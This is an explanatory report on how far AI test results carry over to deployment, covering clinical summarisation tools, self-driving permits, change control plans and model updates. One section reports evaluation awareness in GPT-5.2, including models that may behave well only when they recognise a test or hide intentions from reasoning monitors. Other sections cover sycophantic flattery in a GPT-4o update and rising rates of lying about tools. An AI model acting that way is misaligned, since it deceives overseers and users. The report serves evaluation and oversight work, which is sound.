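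Another Airlock product, NHS England's Safe Summarisation, resembles the tool in the hospital example. It summarises patients' records, and clinicians can edit the summaries. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, participants doubted that clinicians' review would remain a reliable safeguard. They attributed overreliance to the combination of software, clinical setting and work pressure, rather than to the failings of particular clinicians. If they are right, reminding staff to be careful won't do much to reduce it.

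All of this is the opinion of people who know such tools. It is a good reason to look for a decline in scrutiny, but it doesn't provide a rate of decline that a hospital could use.

It would also be easy to mistake a decline in the catch rate for an improvement in the tool. Clinicians correct a share $ps$ of all drafts. If 2% of drafts are faulty and the catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, corrections fall from 1.8% of drafts to 1%. A manager would see almost the same log if the catch rate had stayed at 90% and the share of faulty drafts had fallen to 1.1%. The hospital would send out 240 faulty summaries a year in the first case and about 27 in the second.

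A better tool can even lead to more errors in the summaries sent. Suppose an update halves the share of faulty drafts to 1%, and clinicians, who now see errors half as often, check less carefully and catch only 50% of them. The share of sent summaries with errors would rise from 0.2% to 0.5%. The update lowers that share only if clinicians still catch more than 80% of the faulty drafts.

The Airlock participants suggested watching for shorter review times, fewer or shallower edits and less feedback from users. These signs are easy to track, but the participants recognised that they are ambiguous. A clinician may spend less time on each draft because they have stopped reading it or because they have learned where the errors usually are. Repeating the planted-error exercise every few months would help to distinguish these two explanations, provided the errors are about equally hard to find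 each time.

Lighter review may still be reasonable, because clinicians make mistakes too. Some of the MHRA's expert advisers wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted that they couldn't guarantee 99% accuracy in their own transcription. The hospital should therefore compare the skimmed drafts with the summaries its clinicians used to write, which may have had no second reader. If 1.5% of those summaries contained a medication error and only 1% of the drafts still contained one after skimming, the drafts would be an improvement, as long as their errors were no more serious.

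### Taking the clinician out on purpose

DeepX Health, another company in the Airlock, makes software that analyses magnified photographs of skin lesions and recommends to non-specialists whether to refer a patient for suspected skin cancer. A clinician may confirm the recommendation before anyone acts on it. The company asked whether clinicians could confirm fewer recommendations in stages, and perhaps eventually none, under a predetermined change control plan. Such a plan lists future changes, with the tests and limits for each, and a regulator approves it in advance.

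The company explored no longer having the clinician make the decision, but only in a workshop that used slides, example data and imagined workflows, with no live system. In its account for the MHRA, it describes this as a small change to the workflow with possibly large regulatory consequences. The software and its stated purpose would stay the same, but the clinician would only check quality or have no role at all, which could put the device in a higher risk class.

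The workshop didn't settle whether a plan could cover reduced oversight. According to the MHRA, participants thought reducing oversight was more likely than not to count as a significant change, and they agreed that anything raising the risk class would need a formal reassessment. That seems right for the final stage, because good outcomes while a clinician confirms every case can't show what would happen without that confirmation, however many cases there are.

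The earlier stages could supply the missing evidence if the company designed them for that purpose. Clinicians would record their own verdict before seeing the software's, since a person who has just read "no referral" may be inclined to agree. Each confirmed case would then also test the software alone. When the company moved from confirming every case to confirming a sample, it would have to draw the sample at random. If clinicians checked only cases where the software had low confidence, they would miss the mistakes it made with high confidence.

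Missed cancers may be so rare that estimating their rate takes a large sample. By the rule of three, clinicians would have to check 3,000 "no referral" verdicts and find no missed cancers to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. They would also need to find out later which patients had cancer, because a clinician looking at the same photograph may make the same mistake as the software.

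DeepX's participants noticed that people can also supervise a system beforehand, by selecting its cases. Training data for such software often come from patients whom a clinician has already triaged. A pharmacy would bring in people whom nobody had triaged, so the software would be used on a different mix of lesions. Removing the clinician who comes after the system instead changes what happens to its errors.

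In a case study of a pilot at an NHS trust, Skin Analytics (2024) reported that one of its dermatologists had reviewed every case that its skin cancer software, DERM, judged eligible for discharge. The company considered that the pilot had proved DERM safe and effective, and it planned to drop the review in standard practice. The review was well placed, because a patient sent home by mistake might not see another doctor for months. But the health of patients discharged with the dermatologist's agreement is evidence about DERM and the dermatologist together. Whether dropping the review was justified therefore depends on how often the dermatologist overruled DERM and how many of those patients turned out to have cancer.

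### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators can count a reviewer's corrections, but it is harder for them to tell whether a language model behaves well because it has noticed that it is being tested.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a fresh copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also searched the reasoning for metagaming, their term for thinking about the oversight process, such as how a grader will score the answer.

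| Where the transcripts came from | Judged to be a test | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the score) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
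| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI's private question set | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| OpenAI's private coding test | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The first column of figures measures what the model can tell when asked. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2 was thinking about tests while it worked, because nobody had asked yet and the transcript wasn't finished. The task may also not have been very hard, since the detector relied largely on obvious format clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of its false alarms in real traffic seem to have come from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

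A model may also be able to tell that it is being tested without saying so. The detector recognised every reward-hacking test, but the model stated that it was in an alignment test in only 1.2% of them. (The zeros for coding and mathematics are expected, since those tests aren't about alignment.) A developer who finds few such statements in the model's reasoning therefore can't conclude that it hasn't noticed the test. Williams and colleagues also warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions, which would make searching the reasoning even less useful.

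Whether a result carries over depends on whether the model acts on what it has noticed. Williams and colleagues report that awareness and metagaming appeared to influence the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. This finding is an interpretation of the model's reasoning and doesn't measure how much more the model would have misbehaved if it had noticed nothing.

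Simple arithmetic shows how widely the answer could vary. Let $t$ be the misbehaviour rate in a test, and let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model behaves perfectly because it has recognised the test. All the misbehaviour then comes from the remaining runs, where the rate is

$$u = \frac{t}{1-a}$$

Suppose the test finds misbehaviour in 1% of runs. If the model reacts only when it states its awareness, as it did in 26.8% of the scheming tests, $u$ is about 1.4%, only slightly above the measured rate. If it reacts whenever it engages in metagaming, which happened in 61.87% of the runs, $u$ is 2.6%. But if it reacts in 99% of runs, which its ability to recognise tests would allow, $u$ could be 100%, and the test would set no useful limit on how often the model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect anything.

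There are reasons to expect that awareness of being tested has only a small effect. A model that recognises a competition problem still has to solve it, so awareness probably matters little for tests of ability, unless the model has some reason to do badly on purpose. Poor forecasts don't prove a large effect either. OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts predicted changes in real use badly, but the researchers had picked them from unusual conversations, which alone is enough to explain the failure.

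The worry is more serious for tests of scheming and reward hacking, because a model that cheats only when it expects to get away with it would look best in the tests meant to catch it. Developers could accidentally make this worse by repeatedly choosing whichever version does best in recognisable tests. That may favour versions that behave well in tests over versions that behave well generally.

A test could also exaggerate the danger, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may do something it would refuse to do to a real person. Even then, the harmful act shows that the model is capable of it, so a bad result still carries over better than a clean one.

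Researchers could measure how awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior by running the same tasks with and without the clues that reveal the test, choosing the version at random. Sorting the runs of a single test by whether the model mentioned being tested is less reliable. An outlandish scenario may both reveal the test and make misbehavior more likely, so misbehavior would be correlated with mentions of testing even if awareness had no effect.

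Developers can also make tests harder to recognise by replaying real conversations. The detector judged replayed conversations to be tests about as often as it judged real ones to be, which makes replays a much better guide to ordinary behaviour in this respect. But this comparison favoured replays because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, a new model has to continue conversations in which its predecessor wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice the difference.

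### From a safety driver to an empty seat

California requires manufacturers of self-driving cars to remove supervision in steps, with a separate permit for each step. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. Some provisions took effect immediately and others were to follow over the next few months, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

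A manufacturer starts by testing its car with a test driver. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a test driver as someone in the driver's seat who supervises the car and can take over immediately. Before the car goes on public roads, the manufacturer must test it under controlled conditions that imitate those it is meant for. The manufacturer must also submit a description of its safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the car doesn't pose an unreasonable risk.

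The law firm summary Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets out the next two steps. For most cars they work like this:

| Permit | Who can step in | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | The test driver | Controlled tests and a safety case |
| Driverless testing | Remote staff, if the company uses them | 50,000 miles with a test driver, and a safety case that also covers remote staff, emergency services and misuse |
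| Deployment | Remote staff, if the company uses them | 50,000 miles without a driver, a safety case and recent operating data |

The data for the last step come from the 12 months before the application. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, they include collisions, hard braking and cases in which a car got stuck. The company must also certify that the car can't drive itself outside the conditions it was designed for.

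Kalra and Paddock's calculation shows that the mileage is far too low to establish that a car rarely kills anyone. The rules are useful because their middle step makes the company collect evidence about the car without a person at the wheel before it opens a service. They also sensibly allow cars that will always need someone in the driver's seat to go into general use based on miles with a test driver, because that is closer to how people will use them, although a buyer will probably be less attentive than a professional.

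Miles with a test driver don't directly measure driverless safety, because the driver may prevent the crashes that the company needs to count. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's roads in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), and they reported their disengagements. Suppose a driver takes over ten times in 50,000 miles and the car has no crashes. Without the driver, the car might still have had no crashes, or it might have had five, which is about one every 10,000 miles.

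Counting takeovers doesn't solve this, since a nervous driver takes over when the car would have managed and an overconfident one waits too long. The company can simulate what the car would have done next, but the result depends on how the simulated road users react.

Some failures can't appear while a driver is present. The DMV uses the term "vehicle immobilization" for a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it away. If the same fault happened with a test driver on board, the driver might steer the car out of the way within a few seconds. A company could drive a million miles with test drivers and still have no direct evidence of how often its empty cars would block a road or how quickly it could clear them.

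A car with an empty driver's seat may still have people supervising it remotely. The rules distinguish remote assistants, who advise a car that can't handle a situation, from remote drivers, who steer or brake it from a distance. For driverless cars, the California DMV requires the safety case to explain what triggers a request for remote help, how fast staff respond, how they are trained, and what the average and worst-case communication delays are. Remote staff are part of the tested configuration, just as the clinicians are. If a company tests with one assistant for every five cars and later has one for every fifty, a stranded car may wait much longer for help, even though the software hasn't changed.

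The hospital could copy the middle step. Clinicians on the two pilot wards would skim the drafts, as the hospital wants clinicians to do everywhere, and a pharmacist would then check each summary in full before it went out. This would still protect patients while the hospital tested the lighter review. The clinicians would have to believe that their skim mattered, because they might read less carefully if they knew a pharmacist would catch their mistakes.

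California is less strict once a company has its permit. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) lists seven kinds of change that require a permit modification, from the level of automation to the days the cars run. To amend a deployment permit, a company generally needs an updated safety case and 25,000 more test miles, but the California DMV accepts miles driven with or without a test driver. A company could therefore extend a driverless service to new conditions after testing in those conditions only with a driver in the car.

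## Which results survive a change to the system?

So far, the hospital's tool has stayed the same while its patients, users and reviewers changed. In practice, the supplier will also update the software, perhaps within weeks of the pilot ending, and the hospital will have to decide which of its findings still apply to the new version.

### What can change

According to the MHRA, participants in its February 2026 workshop on updates to medical AI discussed several layers of a language model product that can change: the underlying model, the rules that control how the product uses it, the information it receives and the settings it runs with. A change in one layer can alter how the others behave. The model's tools, its safeguards and the software that runs it can change too. For the discharge tool, the consequences might look like this:

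| What changes | Example | Earlier results in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The supplier moves to a newer model | Every error rate, and whether old failures still occur |
| Prompts | The supplier asks for shorter summaries | Omissions above all, and how easily clinicians spot them |
| Tools | The tool may now edit the medication list itself | Any claim about how much harm an error can do |
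| Retrieval data | The hospital reorganises its records | Accuracy wherever the tool relies on those records |
| Safeguards | The supplier loosens a filter on drug names | Rates that testers measured with the old filter |
| Serving software (the programs that run the model) | The supplier moves to different chips | Potentially everything, though usually by little |

The pilot's bad results carried over well while the configuration stayed the same, but they are weaker evidence about a new model. The old version invented a procedure once in 600 drafts. If the new one has the same error rate, it has a 37% chance of producing another 600 drafts without inventing a procedure, so a clean repeat of the pilot wouldn't show that the supplier had fixed the fault. Ruling out the old rate would take about 1,800 clean drafts. Until then, the hospital should keep warning its staff about invented procedures.

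Some results survive because the testers planned for the change. The maker of TORTUS, for instance, measured drift with its two safeguards on and off in every combination. If it removed one safeguard, it would already have figures for the remaining software. If it had tested only the complete product, it would have to measure drift again.

Changes to serving software are easy to overlook because the model's name and weights stay the same. Such software is the main suspected cause of OpenAI's failed forecast of calculator hacking.

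### Keeping the test when the score has lapsed

The pilot's 2% error rate was measured on the old version, but the hospital can run the same 600 patient records through the new one. The hospital also needs reference answers that don't depend on what the old version wrote. The pilot's edit log is a poor source of these, because it lists corrections to drafts that the new version won't produce. A pharmacist's list of the right medicines for each patient would work for any version. At 15 minutes a record, the lists would take 150 hours to write, but the hospital would have to pay for that work only once.

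Using the same records also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old version made medication errors in 12 drafts, and the new one corrects 9 of those but makes errors in 5 others. The total falls from 12 to 8, but this is weak evidence of improvement. Only the 14 records on which the versions differ help compare them, and if the versions were equally error-prone, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 would happen by chance about 42% of the time. The 5 new errors may matter more than the total, since clinicians have had no practice at spotting them.

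Some of those 14 differences might appear even between two runs of the old version, because language models can answer the same request differently each time. The MHRA's workshop participants warned that ordinary software tests, which require the same output from the same input, don't suit such systems well. Running the old version twice would show the hospital how much disagreement to expect when nothing has changed.

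Reference answers go out of date too, for example when the hospital revises its guidance on blood thinners. They can also be less accurate than the system's answers. Octopath, another product in the AI Airlock, looks for dividing cells in images of tissue. The MHRA reports that Octopath found 32% more of them than pathologists did, and that molecular staining supported a high proportion of its detections. A test that treated the pathologists' counts as correct would score many of those detections as mistakes.

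A fixed set of test cases becomes less representative as a model is used with new patients and equipment, but updating the cases changes the standard that the old version had to meet. A hospital that replaces its test and its model at the same time can't tell which one changed the score. Running the old and new versions of the model on both sets of cases separates the two effects.

### How drug makers reuse old trials

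Makers of biological drugs, which come from living cells, have long faced a similar problem. Moving production to another factory can alter the drug slightly, and nobody wants to repeat years of clinical trials after every move. ICH Q5E (2004), a guideline that drug regulators and manufacturers developed together, describes a comparability exercise for deciding whether the earlier trial data still apply.

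The manufacturer compares the product made before the change with the product made after it, usually starting with laboratory tests of structure, purity and biological activity. The two must be highly similar, though not necessarily identical, and the manufacturer must know enough about the drug to predict that any remaining differences won't make it less safe or effective. If laboratory tests establish this, the guideline requires no new animal or human studies. If they reveal a difference whose effects nobody understands, the manufacturer may have to run some.

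Laboratory tests can miss important effects of a change. In 1998, the maker of Eprex, a drug for anaemia, replaced one of its stabilising ingredients. Over the next few years, an unusual number of patients developed antibodies that attacked both the drug and the natural hormone it copies, and they almost stopped making red blood cells. Researchers have disputed exactly how the new formulation contributed.

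The method applies only partly to AI, because it depends on knowing how laboratory measurements relate to patients' health, and people who test language models know of few comparable relationships. Reynolds's law firm, for instance, had no evidence that a benchmark score predicted how many of its memos would be defective.

The hospital could still follow the guideline's order of work. It would first compare old and new drafts of the same records for errors, omissions, length and layout. Suppose the new drafts are equally accurate but half as long, and nobody knows whether clinicians overlook more in a short draft. The hospital could then repeat the planted-error exercise to find out, without repeating the rest of the pilot.

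### Changes that a regulator accepts in advance

A comparability exercise begins once a manufacturer has decided on a change. Under a predetermined change control plan, like the one DeepX Health considered, the manufacturer chooses the tests earlier and can make the planned changes without asking the regulator again.

*Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, published in August 2026 by IMDRF, an international forum of medical device regulators, divides a plan into three parts. The description of changes lists each planned change, the reason for it and its limits. The change plan sets out the data, test methods and pass marks, and how the manufacturer will release the update and tell users. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

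An update must pass its own tests and still meet the requirements that the earlier version met, including any that the update could affect by accident. An update that fails must not be released, and no update may take the product beyond its original intended purpose. The manufacturer will usually need new approval to revise the plan itself. Without that rule, it could lower a pass mark after seeing the results.

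Under a US law of December 2022 (govinfo, *Predetermined change control plans for devices*), the maker of an approved device needs no supplemental application for a change that is consistent with the device's approved change control plan. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may require a plan to include labelling, performance requirements, and a process for notification if the device doesn't work as intended.

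FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency's current guidance for devices with AI, recommends that a plan have three parts, much like IMDRF's: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities. But a manufacturer benefits from a plan only if the FDA authorises it, which is a strong reason to follow the recommendations. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* gives examples of changes a plan could cover: improved accuracy, compatibility with more kinds of input, and better performance for a particular patient group. A change that isn't in the plan, or that fails its acceptance criteria, needs a new submission.

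The FDA may later revise or add to its guidance on products like the discharge tool. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how it should regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with the same user. A substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market or in use that the developer didn't foresee or plan in its initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose. If another person or company makes the modification, they take on the developer's legal duties.

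For high-risk systems that keep learning in use, the Act says that changes don't count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This is less demanding than the American arrangement in one respect, because the developers of many high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, and it's possible that nobody outside the company has judged whether the planned changes are safe.

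Britain has no formal provision for these plans, but in May 2026 the MHRA published draft regulations that would introduce one. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected adoption date and June 2027 as the date they take effect, subject to Parliament. An approved body, one of the organisations that certify medical devices in Britain, would have to accept a plan before the manufacturer could use it. According to Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026), the plans would be optional. The firm argues that manufacturers delay updates because current law has no formal way to separate controlled, low-risk changes from those that materially affect safety or performance.

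The draft provisions would cover only products that an approved body oversees. Approved bodies don't oversee Class I, the lowest risk class, where Latham & Watkins expect most medical software to stay. TORTUS is in that class, and its maker certified it without an approved body. Companies with Class I software couldn't use a plan, but they also don't need an approved body's permission for an update. They can release improvements quickly, and no approved body checks which old test results they reuse.

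### The same change can be trivial or serious

A plan has to sort changes by importance, and the AI Airlock found that a change's technical type isn't enough to determine this. Retraining a model or revising a prompt may be significant in one product and not in another. The MHRA's workshop participants thought adding training data from patients like those already covered could be a minor change, but extending a product from adults to children probably wouldn't be. Even a small change to the display can be dangerous if it causes people to misread a decimal point.

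PANProfiler Colorectal, software that analyses images of tissue from colorectal cancer, is a fairly easy case. Between versions 1.0 and 1.1, its maker Panakeia refined the dataset, improved its quality checks on the data and optimised the model. The new version performed better, while its purpose, clinical claim, decision logic and risk class stayed the same. Panakeia concluded that current rules could in principle handle such an update, but that the guidance is unclear about when an improvement counts as significant. Panakeia couldn't have used a change control plan, because the product belongs to a category of laboratory test that the British draft leaves out.

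Better average performance doesn't prove that other earlier results still hold. A model trained on cleaner images might cope less well with poor ones, so any earlier evidence about badly stained slides would need checking. A new version can also become more accurate by declining to answer hard cases. The "test replacement rate" proposed in the case study would reveal this. It is the share of cases in which the software gives a definite result and could replace further laboratory tests.

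NHS England's Safe Summarisation is a harder case because its plan allows for a new foundation model, the general-purpose language model the product is built on. The plan also covers changes to prompts, reference data and monitoring. For each kind of change, it specifies the trigger, the evidence required and who must sign it off. Before any change goes ahead, the new version must pass checks on the qualities NHS England would monitor in ordinary use, such as how often the tool invents something and how much it leaves out.

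Under this approach, a new foundation model may count as a major or a minor change, depending on whether it belongs to the same family as the old one and reasons in the same way. The MHRA's workshop participants were more cautious and thought that even a switch to another version of the same foundation model would usually fall outside a plan.

OpenAI's measurements support the participants' view. Lying about tools more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which belong to the same family, so a shared family name is weak evidence that swapping one model for another is a minor change. A plan could still cover a swap safely if it required tests nearly as broad as the original ones, but it would then reduce NHS England's paperwork more than its testing.

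### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU also has a reuse rule for the largest general-purpose models. It is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter covers "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Under its Appendix 2, a developer can compare a new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time.

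The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have completed the Code's full risk assessment, been found to have acceptable risks, and been reported to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about how the model works and behaves, which the Code assumes for a company's own models. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

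The new model counts as similarly safe or safer for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause that harm.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks that are at least state of the art, all its scores are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
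- There are no known differences in the models' architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances (what the model can access and do) or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

A developer whose model qualifies doesn't have to have independent evaluators test it for that risk before release, or give them free access for monitoring afterwards. The developer still has to assess the risk itself. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable one or complete the steps it skipped.

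The rule is sensible for a smaller or weaker version of a model that has already been fully tested. It offers less protection when the new model is no more capable but more inclined to misbehave. Capability benchmarks won't reveal that, and a developer that hasn't tested for a particular tendency has no "known" difference to report. Models from before the Code are also questionable references, because they can be used without having gone through the assessment.

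### An update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

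The update had done well in offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared material before anyone uses it. It had also done well in A/B tests, in which the company gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy. It released the update because of the good test results, and later called that the wrong decision.

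Users probably did like the new version, as the A/B results indicated, but a model can please people by flattering them, so their approval was poor evidence that the update was good for them. Repeating the trial with ten times as many people would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Even if earlier versions had been tested for sycophancy, those results would have been out of date, because the update changed what the model learned to aim for.

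OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a person, and a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that together these changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

### When small changes add up

A product can also drift through a series of updates, each of which is acceptable. Suppose the hospital approves any new version whose medication error rate is at most $\delta$ higher than the previous version's. If the pilot's rate was $e_0$, the rate after $k$ updates can be as high as

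$$e_k = e_0 + k\delta$$

With a starting rate of 2% and an allowance of 0.3 percentage points, ten updates could raise the rate to 5%, or from 480 faulty drafts a year to 1,200, even if every approval followed the rule. If the hospital instead compared each version with the one from the pilot, the rate could never exceed $e_0 + \delta$, or 2.3%.

Comparing each version with the original also makes the drift easier to detect. If the hospital tests each version on a different set of 600 records, chance typically moves the difference between two measured rates by about 0.8 percentage points, so the hospital would probably not notice a real increase of 0.3 points. After ten such increases, the latest version would differ from the original by 3 points, nearly three times what chance typically produces at those higher rates.

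IMDRF recommends that manufacturers compare each planned change with the unchanged version and, where possible, describe the combined effect of all the changes. Both are necessary because changes that are harmless separately may be harmful together, as happened with GPT-4o. Numan's health assistant was a similar example in the AI Airlock. Medical test results, a long-term memory and advice tailored to a person's condition might each be low-risk, but workshop participants thought the combination looked less like a wellness app and more like a medical device. A manufacturer with ten changes has to test the combination that people will use, but not all 1,024 possible combinations.

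American law has a version of this remedy. Many device makers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. According to govinfo, if the existing device has a change control plan, the maker may compare the new device only with the version that preceded any changes made under the plan. This doesn't stop drift entirely, because each new clearance can supply a new starting point.

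The hospital should still compare an update with the version it's using now. If earlier updates had cut the error rate to 1%, a version with a 2% rate would match the original but double the errors that patients now face. Suppliers eventually retire old models, so the hospital should also keep the original drafts to compare against when it can no longer run the model that wrote them.

### Is this the model that was tested?

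Hospitals usually reach a language model over the internet, so they can't see which version answers them. Even the developer may not notice a change. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described three faults that made its Claude models worse between August and early September of that year.

The first fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but that share rose to 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. Another fault occasionally made a model insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The last involved a compiler, a program that translates code for particular chips. A change in how the software selected each word exposed a bug that sometimes made the software overlook the most likely word.

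Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the problem that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Even a thorough test of the weights on a separate machine wouldn't have revealed that a request had gone to the wrong server. Anthropic has since committed to running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

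A deployer that runs the model itself can check whether the weights have changed by computing a digital fingerprint of the file that contains them and comparing it with the one from the pilot. This doesn't detect changes to the rest of the software. A deployer that rents the model can ask for a fixed, dated version instead of a name that always points to the newest one, and for notice of any other change, but it has to trust the supplier to do both.

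To check independently, the hospital can save the tool's responses to a fixed set of prompts during the pilot and send the same prompts again later. Single responses will differ by chance, so it has to compare the overall pattern. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a method for doing this with about ten responses to each prompt. The researchers applied it to 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave measurably different responses from the weights Meta had released. Such a difference could come from a compressed copy of the model, for example, and the new responses aren't necessarily worse, but the hospital can't assume that its earlier results still apply.

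Tests can easily miss faults that affect few requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, 100 independent prompts have a 55% chance of including at least one, and it takes about 375 to reach 95%. Even then, testers can detect the fault only if the wrong server gives a recognisably different answer. The prompts also may not be independent. In Anthropic's case, a person whose request had reached the wrong server was likely to be sent back there, so some customers had much worse service than average.

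### Systems that update themselves

These checks work best when a system changes only at identifiable updates. But an AI agent may save notes for later tasks, rewrite its own instructions or build new tools, so its behaviour can change while its weights and version number stay the same. Participants in the MHRA's workshop worried that a continuously training product might count as undergoing one significant change after another.

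Suppose the discharge tool learns from clinicians' corrections. On the pilot wards, clinicians check every draft against the record. When clinicians start to skim, they leave more errors uncorrected, and the tool may treat those errors as approved. Lighter review would then let more errors through and also teach the tool to make more of them. The pilot could not have shown this effect because its clinicians checked every draft.

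The supplier could test how the system learns as well as its starting version. For example, it could run 20 copies of the tool through separate simulated histories of 1,000 drafts each, then check how each copy behaves at the end. Although the copies would process 20,000 drafts in total, they would provide only 20 trials of whether learning makes the tool behave badly. If all 20 copies still behave well, the 95% upper limit on the share of copies that would behave badly is about 14%, and this limit applies only to histories of that length and kind.

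A more practical response is to let the system learn but not use what it has learned until someone has tested it. Each month, the supplier could save the tool's notes and instructions, compare that version with the original on the hospital's reference records, and release it only if it passes. This gives up some of the benefit of learning quickly, but the tool then changes in separate versions rather than continuously. The hospital can also return to an earlier version, which participants in the MHRA's workshop considered essential to a change control plan. They warned that returning to work without AI may be much harder, because staffing and routines will have adapted to it.

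If the tool learned separately on each ward, there would be even less evidence about each version. IMDRF allows for plans in which a product changes differently at different sites, and such changes might suit each ward better than a single version could. But if the tools on 20 wards each learn from that ward's clinicians, the hospital has 20 systems to test, and a month without errors on one ward is only weak evidence about the other 19.

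## What does clinical trial reporting teach about recording a test?

People who want to reuse a test result usually weren't there for the test. For example, a second hospital that is thinking of buying the discharge tool can't tell from the pilot report whether the first hospital left out awkward cases, or whether the supplier ran another pilot that went badly. Doctors have the same problem with drug trials, and regulators and medical journals have spent decades developing rules to deal with it.

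A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials before approval. In phase 1, researchers give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find out what doses they tolerate. In phase 2, they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and at what dose. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, usually assigned at random. Phase 4 studies follow the approved drug in ordinary use. The hospital pilot, with two wards and no comparison group, is closer to phase 2 than to phase 3.

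### What a stranger needs to know about a trial

Researchers are supposed to register a trial in a public database before it starts, so that other people know it exists even if nobody publishes the results. Without a register, a company can run many tests and publish only the best result. Suppose the supplier ran ten pilots like the hospital's, each with 600 drafts and a true medication error rate of 2%. The pilots would average 12 errors, but the one with the fewest would typically have about 7. The supplier could publish only that pilot and advertise an error rate of 1.2% without changing any data.

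The register entry also names the primary outcome, the measurement that will decide whether the treatment worked. Researchers who choose it after seeing the results can often find something that improved. If a treatment has no effect on any of 20 independent measurements, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

When the trial ends, the researchers account for every participant. CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomized trials that many medical journals endorse, covers how many people joined, how many received the treatment and how many the researchers analysed, with reasons for each loss. Suppose 700 patients left the two wards during the pilot, and clinicians wrote 100 of the summaries themselves because those patients' records were too complicated for the tool. If the tool had written those 100 summaries and made a medication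 error in 10% of them, its error rate for all 700 patients would be 3.1%, rather than the 2% found in the 600 summaries it did write.

Researchers also record every adverse event, meaning anything bad that happens to a participant, whether or not they think the drug caused it. One broken wrist looks like an accident, but twelve among patients on the drug and two among a similar number on the placebo suggest that the drug makes people dizzy. Nobody would notice this pattern if each doctor recorded only the injuries that seemed relevant.

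To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must report the results of all its phase 2 and phase 3 trials to the FDA, including those it doesn't publish. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues point out in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022) that the agency also receives the trial plans before the trials begin. A company therefore can't hide a disappointing trial from the FDA or switch a trial's primary outcome unnoticed.

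### Antidepressant trials that disappeared

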